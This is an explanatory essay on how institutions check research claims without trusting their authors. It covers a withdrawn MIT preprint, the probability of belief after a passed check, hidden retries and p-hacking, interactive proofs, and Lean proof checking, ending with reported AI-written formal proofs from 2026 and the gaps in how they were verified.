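# Checking research without trusting the researcher: how institutions replace personal credibility with checkable procedures

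## Why not simply trust a researcher with a good reputation?

A checkable procedure is a fixed series of steps that lets someone other than the person making a claim find out whether it is true. Examples include recounting the ballots after an election and sending an auditor to a warehouse to count the stock a company lists in its accounts. The alternative is testimony, a claim that people accept because someone said it, without seeing the evidence. Most scientific results reach most people as testimony, and people judge it largely by what they know about the researcher, such as where she works and what her colleagues think of her. Mathematicians, experimental scientists, election officials, arms inspectors and auditors have tried to replace some of that personal credibility with checks that would work even if the person making the claim were dishonest, careless or biased. Their success varies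 a good deal by field.

### A preprint from MIT

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it. He described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. By his account, the company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. It introduced the tool in three waves and assigned teams to the waves at random, so that the teams still waiting could serve as a comparison. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best of them nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

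Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called the paper "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor said he was "floored", Lahart reported in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* in the Wall Street Journal. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. On 16 May 2025, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the server hosting the preprint to mark it as withdrawn.

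Readers had many reasons to believe Toner-Rodgers, but few of them were evidence about the laboratory. He was in MIT's economics programme, which accepts about 40 of some 800 applicants a year. He had worked at the New York Fed on research that nobody has since challenged, and had presented his findings at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the leading organisation in the field. His paper was also detailed, describing more than 1.6 million entries from the scientists' work logs and a survey with 447 replies. The figures are consistent: waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists add up to 1,018, and 7.8 log entries a week from each of them over four years come to about 1.6 million. But an author can make figures consistent without running an experiment. Outsiders did not know which company was involved, so they could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place, and only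 Toner-Rodgers had seen the records.

In a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart traced the doubts about the study to Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. Elkan thought the tool was too good for May 2022, when its rollout had supposedly begun. He knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the study described, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success quiet. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. Meanwhile, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web domain corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

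Specialists saw other warning signs once they looked. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, posted on the blog The BS Detector the day of MIT's statement, the materials scientist Ben Shindel pointed out that hardly any company spreads its research so evenly over metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. He also noticed that a chart of the new materials' novelty looked strikingly similar to one in an earlier study of drugs, although a single scale of novelty makes little sense across such different substances. Shindel suspected that the paper would have passed peer review at an economics journal if it had attracted less attention. Dugan and Lahart compared two early drafts and found that the number of research teams had dropped from 421 to 221 in five months.

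None of this proves what happened. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that he had real data from a company and had forged only the agreement to use it. Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. MIT kept its review confidential, citing student privacy law, so the public also has to take the university's verdict partly on trust.

The paper's admirers held a belief whose evidence only other people had or could assess. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, a term from a 1985 paper by the philosopher John Hardwig, whose argument Miller and Freiman set out in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. Hardwig believed that he knew what causes lung cancer, yet he had not seen the evidence, lacked the training to weigh it, and could not have gathered the evidence for all his beliefs of this kind in one lifetime. Experts depend on other experts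 in the same way, even within their own field, so it would be unfair to call the paper's admirers unusually gullible. Philosophers still dispute whether this dependence makes trust indispensable to science, but few would deny that it exists.

The student's work at MIT was subject to oversight by people and institutions that could examine it and correct or stop it. He had advisers and seminar audiences, journal referees would review the paper, and a disciplinary committee could step in if needed. This oversight eventually stopped the paper, but only after a stranger wrote in. For most of a year before that, the people involved had examined the argument but assumed the experiment had taken place.

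### Deceit, error and motivated reasoning

An author who seems honest may be lying, mistaken, or convinced of a conclusion because she wanted it to be true. A good reputation makes each of these somewhat less likely, and readers are right to give it some weight. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five startling results from unknown researchers is wrong, compared with one in ten from famous researchers. A reader who believes only the famous researchers halves the risk of accepting a wrong result, but still can't tell which of their results are wrong.

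The case for relying on reputation to prevent deceit is that liars have something to lose. Miller and Freiman describe a game-theoretic version, in which researchers exchange results repeatedly. Each could gain by cheating once, but colleagues reward those who were reliable last time and punish those who were not, so honesty is the better strategy in the long run. This works only if victims discover the deceit and can retaliate. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold objected that some exchanges happen only once, that some researchers cannot tell when a colleague has misled them, and that junior researchers are in no position to retaliate. Hardwig added that institutions often fail to punish fraud at all. A deceiver also has every reason to acquire the marks of a good reputation. Field research by Susann Wagenknecht, which Miller and Freiman also discuss, suggests that scientists may give a colleague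 from a prestigious institution more credit for a claim that looks doubtful on its face, even though such claims are the ones for which they most need something better than reputation.

A sincere researcher can still be wrong, and questioning her motives or watching her manner will not reveal the error, because she believes what she says. Her reputation is some evidence of competence, but only of general competence, and often in a neighbouring subject. Acemoglu and Autor are distinguished labour economists, but the weak points Shindel found concerned crystal structures and how materials companies organise their work. Agreement among respected people does not settle the matter either if they all draw on the same evidence. Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, recalls that experts for decades advised people to avoid eggs and butter and to eat margarine, until researchers found that some margarines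 carried risks of their own and that an egg or two a day was safe.

Motivated reasoning, the habit of testing an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one, lies somewhere between the two. A researcher who reruns her analysis whenever the answer disappoints her, and stops as soon as it pleases her, can report the final answer in good faith. In an extreme case described by Paulson, some believers in a flat Earth ran experiments that detected its curvature or rotation, then rejected the result. Well-known scientists are far better trained than that, but many became known for a particular theory and so have more invested in the answer than a newcomer would. Reputation may therefore be a worse guide to a researcher's impartiality than to her competence. Readers can also reason this way, although the MIT case is not a simple example. Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gaps between workers, and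 Acemoglu doubted that it would make them much more productive. Toner-Rodgers's results contradicted them both, which may have made the results easier to believe.

Miller and Freiman also report the philosopher Gloria Origgi's doubt about the marks of reputation. Nobody knows exactly how closely an affiliation or a journal's rank tracks reliability, or how much weight other people give it, and one admirer's confidence may rest on another's. Scientists can also trust too little. The philosopher Kristina Rolin, whom Miller and Freiman also cite, argues that sexist bias can lead scientists to distrust sound work by women.

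### From the gentleman's word to rules and numbers

The wish to do without personal authority is at least as old as modern science. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, has had the motto *Nullius in verba* since its 1662 charter, and today explains it as "take nobody's word for it". The phrase comes from the Roman poet Horace, who wrote that he had sworn loyalty to no master's words.

What the founders meant by the motto is less certain. Greg Dawes, a philosopher at the University of Otago, rejects the popular version "nothing in words" as a mistranslation and considers two other readings. The first is that the founders may have meant only that the Society owed no allegiance to Aristotle or anyone else, just as Horace was refusing to join any one school of philosophy. On that reading, a fellow could still freely accept other people's reports. The second is that one should see for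 oneself. This reading is supported by the founders' having also considered the biblical phrase "test all things" as a motto. And when the Society met for its elections on St Andrew's Day in 1663, one fellow said he would have preferred St Thomas's Day, because Thomas would not believe until he had put his fingers into the holes. He was joking, but he explicitly linked the remark to the motto, so at least some of the early fellows understood it as a demand for first-hand evidence.

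Nobody could have met that demand for long. Paulson notes that a fellow could once bring a new microscope to a meeting and let the others look through it. Scientists now work with equipment that few people will ever see. They also have to trust others when they work in their own laboratories. The historian Keith Thomas observed in the London Review of Books in 1994 that experimenters must assume that their materials are correctly labelled, that the printed tables are accurate and that their technicians are not playing tricks on them. They could test any of these assumptions, but only by taking somebody's word for something else.

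Thomas was reviewing Steven Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the best-known account of how the early fellows coped. Shapin argued that they adopted the manners of gentlemen. Seventeenth-century writers judged a report by whether it was plausible, whether other witnesses agreed, and whether the speaker knew the subject. Each test could mislead, since the truth may be surprising and a practised liar is consistent. The only test everybody accepted was the integrity of a witness with nothing to gain, and in Shapin's view the English ascribed that above all to gentlemen, whose wealth made them independent. To doubt a gentleman's word was to call him a liar, and could lead to a duel. People of lower rank had to rely on the standing of others. When the Delft draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw tiny animals swimming in pond water through his microscope, he asked eight prominent locals to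 vouch for him, mostly clergymen and lawyers with no technical knowledge.

Shapin's most striking evidence concerns Robert Boyle, the leading English experimenter of the time. Boyle employed perhaps two to six assistants on a busy day, and historians know the names of only two. The assistants built the apparatus, ran experiments and sometimes wrote the reports. Boyle once sent a servant to stand in the cold and report whether water that had been heated froze faster. Readers who trusted Boyle's word were therefore trusting people they had never heard of, and Boyle could blame those people when an experiment failed.

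Thomas thought the chapter on the assistants brilliant and the larger thesis overstated. Boyle did reject the evidence of common divers, who said they felt no extra weight under water, but he gave sensible physical reasons and he was right. Writers of the period also considered simple people candid, and courtiers were notorious for flattery. The objection weakens the claim that gentlemen were almost the only people believed, but not the point that the new science relied on testimony. Shapin thought that people in modern societies trust institutions, much as passengers board a plane without asking who the pilot is. But he also thought that personal trust survives inside small groups of specialists, sometimes a dozen or twenty people who all know each other. Toner-Rodgers first presented his results at a departmental lunch, to an audience of about two dozen.

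The historian Theodore Porter asked why institutions came to prefer rules and numbers to expert judgement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that experts seldom adopt strict rules voluntarily. Secure, respected professions prefer to rely on their own discretion, and rules spread where experts are exposed to powerful outsiders who do not trust them. Porter's main American example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to justify dams and flood defences to Congress while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its plans. Under that pressure, the Corps standardised how it estimated costs and benefits. Victorian actuaries in Britain, by contrast, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace the judgement of a man of experience and character.

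On Porter's account, rules spread because they help experts defend their decisions, which doesn't guarantee that the decisions are better. A number helps a suspicious outsider only if the outsider can trace its source. Toner-Rodgers's paper was full of numbers, but hardly anyone could trace the important ones.

### The same verdict for every author

Under a checkable procedure, the verdict on a claim should not depend on who makes it. A department that confirms the source of every student's data accuses none of them, and a supervisor does not have to single out a student she likes. Such procedures also help researchers without connections. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper from Delft, relied on eight respected witnesses to vouch for what he saw through his microscopes, which he would not have needed if others could have repeated his procedure. Readers can still use reputation to decide what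 to read first, as long as they do not use it in place of the check.

The MIT case shows roughly how to design a check that does not depend on the researcher's honesty. Toner-Rodgers has said that he forged a data-use agreement, and whoever controlled corningresearch.com could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. A professor who asked a student for the agreement, or wrote to a contact the student had supplied, would still be relying on the student. If she found the company's legal department herself, she could ask it whether the company had agreed to share its data, and she would not have to trust the student for the answer. She would still not know whether he had analysed the data correctly.

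## When does an author's honesty stop mattering?

A phone call to a company's legal department is a better check on a student's data than an agreement he hands over himself, because a false claim is much less likely to pass the first check. A reader can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how strongly to believe a claim that has passed a check.

### Belief after a passed check

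Imagine 200 research claims, 100 true and 100 false, and a reader who cannot tell them apart. Before any check, she should give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Statisticians call this starting belief the prior. Suppose a check passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so that 95 true claims and 5 false ones pass. Since 95 of the 100 passing claims are true, a pass should raise her belief that a claim is true from 50% to 95%.

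The general rule has the same form. If p is the prior, t the share of true claims that pass and f the share of false claims that pass, then:

belief after a pass = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If a check passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 95/5, or 19, so even odds become 19 to 1. A check that passes every claim multiplies the odds by 1, so a pass is no evidence for the claim, however elaborate the check is.

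The share f is the check's false-pass rate, the probability that it accepts a false claim, and it depends on who is making the claims. The 5% might hold for authors who made honest mistakes and didn't know how the check worked. An author who knows how it works and is willing to scheme may get false claims through far more often. Suppose she succeeds 60% of the time, and every false claim comes from an author like her. Then 95 true claims and 60 false ones pass, and belief in a claim that passes should be 95/155, or about 61%.

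Most readers would not assume that everyone who is wrong is scheming. If one false claim in ten comes from a schemer, 10.5% of false claims pass the check, and a reader should be 90% confident in a claim that passes. If half of false claims come from schemers, that confidence drops to 75%. To know which figure to use, the reader has to estimate how many authors would cheat and whether this one is among them, a judgment of character the check was supposed to spare her.

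She can avoid this only if schemers are hardly better than anyone else at getting false claims past the check. Designers of checks therefore imagine a worst-case author, who knows the check and does everything possible to pass it with a false claim. A check is sound if its false-pass rate stays below a stated limit whatever the author does. The author's honesty stops mattering to the check only when this worst-case rate is low. If the limit is 5%, a pass in the example above justifies at least 95% confidence in the claim, whether schemers make none of the false claims or all of them.

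### What reputation still does

An author's reputation for honesty still affects the prior, the probability a reader gives a claim before checking it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true if its author is unknown, 50% if the author is respected and 90% if the author is celebrated. Every check passes 95% of true claims. The sound checks each pass 5% of false claims, and the weak check passes 60% of them.

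| Author | Before any check | After one weak check | After one sound check | After two independent sound checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10% | 15% | 68% | 98% |
| Respected | 50% | 61% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Celebrated | 90% | 93% | 99.4% | 99.97% |

The weak check barely narrows the gap between the unknown author and the celebrated one, but two sound checks reduce it from 80 percentage points to about two. The ratio between their odds stays the same, but few decisions depend on the difference between odds of 40 to 1 and odds of 3,000 to 1. Multiplying the effects of the two checks is valid only if they fail independently. If the second check misses every false claim that the first one misses, belief in the unknown author's claim stays near 68%.

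Very surprising claims need more checks. If a claim starts with a one in a thousand chance of being true, one sound check raises that chance to only 2%, two raise it to 27% and three to 87%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) is the best-known application of this reasoning to research. Ioannidis imagined a team testing 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, when only about ten have one. The team's test detects 60% of the real links and wrongly passes 5% of the other variants. A variant that passes is about 12 times more likely to be one of the ten than it was before the test, but the chance is still only 0.12%.

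Ioannidis then added bias, which he defined as the share of analyses that researchers report as positive when they should have come out negative. With a bias of 10%, the chance falls to 0.044%. He calculated that a good randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working would be right about 85% of the time, and that most other kinds of medical study do much worse.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. They argued that the model weakened every kind of study so much that none could supply more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same title, answered that the two sides' methods were practically identical. He also gave a formula showing that, with prior odds R and bias u, even an otherwise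 perfect test cannot raise belief above 1 − u/(R + u). With a bias of 10%, that ceiling is 91% for a prior probability of 50% and 53% for a prior probability of 10%. The dispute was over how strong the evidence from medical studies is, which does not affect the ceiling. A larger study reduces errors from chance, but it does not remove a way for authors to get false claims through.

### Hidden retries

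Selective reporting is a typical source of such bias, and it can ruin a check even if the author runs every test correctly. Suppose an author can take a test with a 5% false-pass rate 20 times and report only a pass. A false claim has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of failing every time, so it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that to only about 61% after seeing the reported pass, much as if a schemer had written it.

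Researchers can get a similar effect from a single experiment. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often a flexible researcher would find one at the usual 5% threshold. Having two outcome measures to choose from, or to average, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%. Collecting more data after a disappointing result raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether and how to account for gender to 11.7%, and choosing which of three experimental conditions to report to 12.6%. A researcher who did all four would find a false effect 61% of the time.

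The three psychologists also demonstrated this with real students. They played 20 undergraduates one of two songs each and found, using a legitimate statistical test, that those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than the rest. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) later simulated 12 ways of hunting for a significant result, known as p-hacking. A researcher who could choose among ten unrelated outcomes got a false positive about 40% of the time, and larger samples did not lower that rate.

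This can happen without anyone lying. Simmons and his colleagues thought that most researchers try to be honest, and attributed the problem to unclear choices and motivated reasoning. Dishonesty can push the false-positive rate above 61%, because an author willing to invent her data can pass a significance test every time. Simmons and his colleagues acknowledged that their proposed disclosure rules would not stop deliberate deception.

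Retries do not always make a pass less informative, because they also help true claims pass. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the example of a weak study with only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. P-hacking might double that chance to 40% while also doubling the false-pass rate from 5% to 10%. The ratio between the two rates is still 4, so a pass is as informative as before. But if a check already passes 95% of true claims, retries can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, while the false-pass rate can rise much further.

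Statisticians can compensate for retries by demanding stronger evidence, but authors may respond by trying more often. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) calculated a threshold that allows for this response. In their model, a researcher collects new samples until one gives a significant result or she runs out of time, then reports only the best result. Using data from studies in medicine and the social sciences, they concluded that journals should set the nominal threshold at about 1% to keep the actual false-pass rate at 5%. For a common two-sided test, this raises the required score from 1.96 to 2.57. The correction works when authors' opportunities are limited in the way the model assumes, but an author who was sure of 20 attempts would still get a false claim through 18% of the time.

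Selective publication can have the same effect as hidden retries, even if no researcher retries. If ten teams each test a false claim once and only a team with a positive result publishes, readers see what they would have seen if one author had made ten attempts and reported only a positive one. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, they had published only three as negative and another five as positive. By the paper's formula, if every positive result is published but only one in ten negative results is, 34% of the published tests of a false claim will appear to support it when the false-positive rate is 5%.

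Several positive results are more convincing than one, provided that readers know how many teams tried. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) considered ten studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, of a claim with prior odds of 1 to 10. Their formula gives a 20% probability that the claim is true if at least one study is positive, and 90% if at least three are. But "at least three" includes the cases in which eight or nine are positive, as one would expect if the claim were true. If exactly three of the ten were positive, the same assumptions would put the probability below 1%.

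### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

Computer scientists have designed checks that guard against false claims from any author, however dishonest. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a verifier, who asks questions and can toss coins in secret. A prover who follows the procedure must almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, even with unlimited computing power, may have more than a very small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

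The handout *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* gives a common illustration, in which a colour-blind verifier has two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. The prover says that she can tell them apart. The verifier shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She then has to say whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if she can see the colours, but if she can't, no strategy gives her more than a one in two chance of being right in each round. Her chance of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds without seeing the colours is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

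A verifier who gave a prover only one chance in a thousand of being right should be 99.9% confident in her claim once she has passed every round, even if she is a notorious liar. Repetition helps the verifier because the prover has to pass every round, whereas an author who can hide failed attempts needs to pass only once.

According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier does not have to trust the prover, only "the randomness of its own coin tosses". A check's trusted base is the people, tools and assumptions that must still be right for its result to be valid. The two-ball test has a small trusted base, but a flaw in it could let a prover pass without seeing any colours. If the coin came up "swap" 60% of the time, a prover who always answered "swap" would pass 20 rounds about once in 27,000 attempts. If there were a mirror behind the verifier, she would pass every time, and if one ball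 had a scratch, she could use it to tell the balls apart.

The test also convinces only the verifier. A film of all 20 rounds would prove little to anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the swaps in advance. Anyone who reads the verifier's report therefore has to trust the verifier instead of the prover.

The same design works for some mathematical claims. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a test of whether two networks of points and lines differ or are the same network with the points numbered differently. The verifier picks one network, renumbers its points at random and asks the prover which one he started from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered network could have come from either, so she can only guess. The verifier has to keep his choice secret, since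 a prover who saw it could answer correctly every time.

Few empirical claims can take this form. No series of coin tosses would have shown whether 1,018 scientists had used an AI tool.

### When the reader can follow the argument

Authors usually offer readers an argument instead. In the essay "Argument Screens Off Authority", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, asked how much an author's standing should count once a reader has the whole argument. He imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else might give the geologist a 90% chance of being right and the teenager 10%. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist keeps at most a slight advantage. But if one speaker's argument is good and the other's is poor, learning that they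 have the same credentials does not make their claims equally plausible.

Yudkowsky explains that a true claim tends to leave evidence, which leads experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good evidence exists, and someone who already has the evidence no longer needs the clue. In probability terms, the argument screens off the authority. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate.

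A sound check outweighs the author's reputation, but a complete argument screens it off, making it irrelevant. This requires the reader to be able to assess the whole argument, including whatever the author left out. Yudkowsky accepted that this never quite happens. An expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence, and some steps depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire, so her word keeps a little extra weight even beside an equally good argument from a non-expert. Her word keeps nearly all its weight for a reader who cannot follow the argument at all.

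Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests that people who know a clever speaker can talk them into terrible conclusions have good reason not to act on every argument they cannot refute. When an author is dishonest, a non-expert may therefore be safer relying on a simple check than on a long argument. Even experts may see only part of the argument, as Toner-Rodgers's readers did.

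### Conditions for a sound check

Before readers can disregard an author's character, a check has to meet five conditions:

1. The author fixes the claim beforehand. Otherwise she can wait for the results and claim whatever they happen to support. Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, serves this purpose. The claim should also specify how large an effect would count as success, because real effects vary in size, while Bayesian models like Ioannidis's treat each hypothesis as simply true or false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines.
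2. The author does not select the evidence. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses and has overstated the stock in ten of them. An auditor who visits 20 at random will miss all ten about 10% of the time. If the company chooses the 20, it can make sure that he always does.
3. The error rate holds against a worst-case author. A rate measured on honest mistakes is not enough, and even a rate measured on past cheats may be too low once authors have studied the check.
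4. The checker is independent, which means that the author does not choose, pay or instruct him, and that he does not share her likely errors. If a checker waves through one in ten of the claims he should have failed, a pass on the 95% check justifies a belief of only 87% from an even prior.
5. Someone reports every result, including the failures and the abandoned attempts. Readers need to know how many times a claim could have passed before they can tell what one pass is worth.

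## How can a proof or a published number be checked without trusting its source?

A mathematical proof can come close to meeting all five conditions, because the author fixes the theorem in advance and puts all the evidence on the page. However, readers may not be able to check every step reliably. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of twelve referees spent several years checking it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014.

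Proof assistants are programs in which an author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, where steps can't be skipped with "clearly" or "it is easy to see". Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, and the AI companies that published proofs of famous conjectures in late 2026 used it too.

### A proof in three lines

Lean's library builds the natural numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. It defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The first rule means that adding 0 on the right changes nothing. Neither rule covers adding 0 on the left, so someone has to prove that this changes nothing either:

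```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The first line is the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The second line covers n = 0. The word "rfl", short for reflexivity, means that both sides are the same once Lean applies the definitions, and 0 + 0 reduces to 0 by the first rule. The third line covers every later number. It takes the result for k, 0 + k = k, and adds 1 to both sides to get (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. By the second rule, the left side is the same as 0 + (k + 1), so the statement also holds for k + 1.

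Lean expands these lines into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a program of several thousand lines that checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel should reject any bad proof, even if the rest of the software is faulty or the author is anonymous, hostile or a machine. If an author changes the statement to 0 + n = n + 1, for example, the first case requires 0 to equal 1, so the proof fails. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof checker in the late 1960s.

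Readers don't need to know how many times an author tried to prove a theorem, because a sound proof-checking kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false statement. In a statistical test, undisclosed retries can make the result invalid.

### What readers still have to trust

The kernel itself may contain a mistake. Matthieu Sozeau and other developers of Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. One of these bugs was in a part of the kernel that mishandled data types with more than 255 cases, and in 2015 programmers used it to prove a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, an author could have used the bug to prove any theorem. Honest mathematicians were unlikely to run into it, but an author who looks for such bugs can keep retrying, which makes her more likely to find one.

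Developers fix these bugs when they learn of them, and users can then run old proofs through the corrected kernel. Users can also export a Lean proof and run it through a kernel written by someone else. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says one of its 2026 proofs was also checked this way, with a program called nanoda. To pass both checks, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each program. That is much harder, but it is still possible because both sets of programmers implement the same logic and may misread it in the same way.

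A proof also rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. But an author can add others, so she could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A reader can catch this in seconds with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

Definitions take more care to check. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so its library defines 3 − 5 as 0. An author can therefore prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false under ordinary subtraction. The library also defines division by zero as zero. These conventions are sensible and Lean's users know them, but a long project may contain hundreds of definitions that its author made up and that readers may not know.

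The formal statement may not mean what readers think it means. A theorem about all numbers greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist. In a real project, the contradictory conditions might be pages apart. A hostile author can even redefine the plus sign. A careful reader therefore writes the statement in her own file, using the standard library's definitions, and has the proof checker Lean test whether the author's proof proves it.

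Checking a proof with a second kernel does not help against a misleading statement, because both kernels check the same statement. Besides these four items, readers rely on the computer and on the compiler that turned the kernel's code into a program, and someone could have tampered with either.

### The AI-written proofs of October and November 2026

A reader checking a formal proof needs to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof itself. NDTV reported that in September 2026 Claude, working largely on its own, completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The project ran to 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read closely. But the theorem is about whole numbers and their powers, and a mathematician can compare its formal statement with the familiar one in a minute. The theorems that AI models proved in the next two months are harder to state.

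OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October. A wave can concentrate into a sharp peak at a single instant, and the conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how sharply it can do so on average over a stretch of time. OpenAI formalized the proof in Lean by the next day and published both the ordinary and formal versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). To be sure that the formal theorem matches the 1991 conjecture, a reader has to check how it measures a wave's roughness, and for which waves and dimensions the limit holds. Earlier work by human mathematicians showed that the conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Anyone who uses the new proof to establish the Kakeya conjecture therefore relies on that earlier work too.

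On the day of that publication, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to this 27-year-old conjecture, the time any method needs to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of yes-or-no variables. Both companies told the magazine Science that Lean had formally verified their results, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) found that the theorem OpenAI had put into Lean was weaker than the one it had announced. The kernel could not have caught this mismatch because it checks only what is written in Lean.

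Anthropic's paper, quoted by Novaknown, states that AI models, "not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one". These were other copies of the models that had written the proof. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so they are not independent checkers in the sense of the fourth condition. Their comparison could not affect the result of the kernel's check on the formal theorem, but it was Anthropic's main evidence that the formal theorem matched the printed one. OpenAI recruited three academics to organise a human review, without paying them or asking them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

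The statement was again the delicate part in November, when both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two formulas also differ only in their signs for larger tables. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for computing the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, so that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

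Anthropic's paper is titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field*. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and in some fields 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in those fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal theorem that the permanent is hard over every field would therefore be false, and mathematicians need a different polynomial for those fields, as *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, explains. The theorem would also be weaker if its formal version let a calculation use only the constants 0 and 1, because it would then rule out fewer shortcuts than Valiant had in mind.

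Anthropic's formal proof of VP ≠ VNP fills 324 files and about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's, released a few hours later, has 440,000 lines. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that three independently written checkers had passed Anthropic's proof before any human mathematician had gone through it. Anthropic noted in its documentation that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, which may not capture everything in the paper. Neither company proved the more famous P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, while an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026).

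On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. OpenAI's models found a method that takes about n^2.25 and proved that no method does better as n grows. Establishing the exponent requires both results. Root.cz reported that OpenAI had formalised the paper's main claims in Lean.

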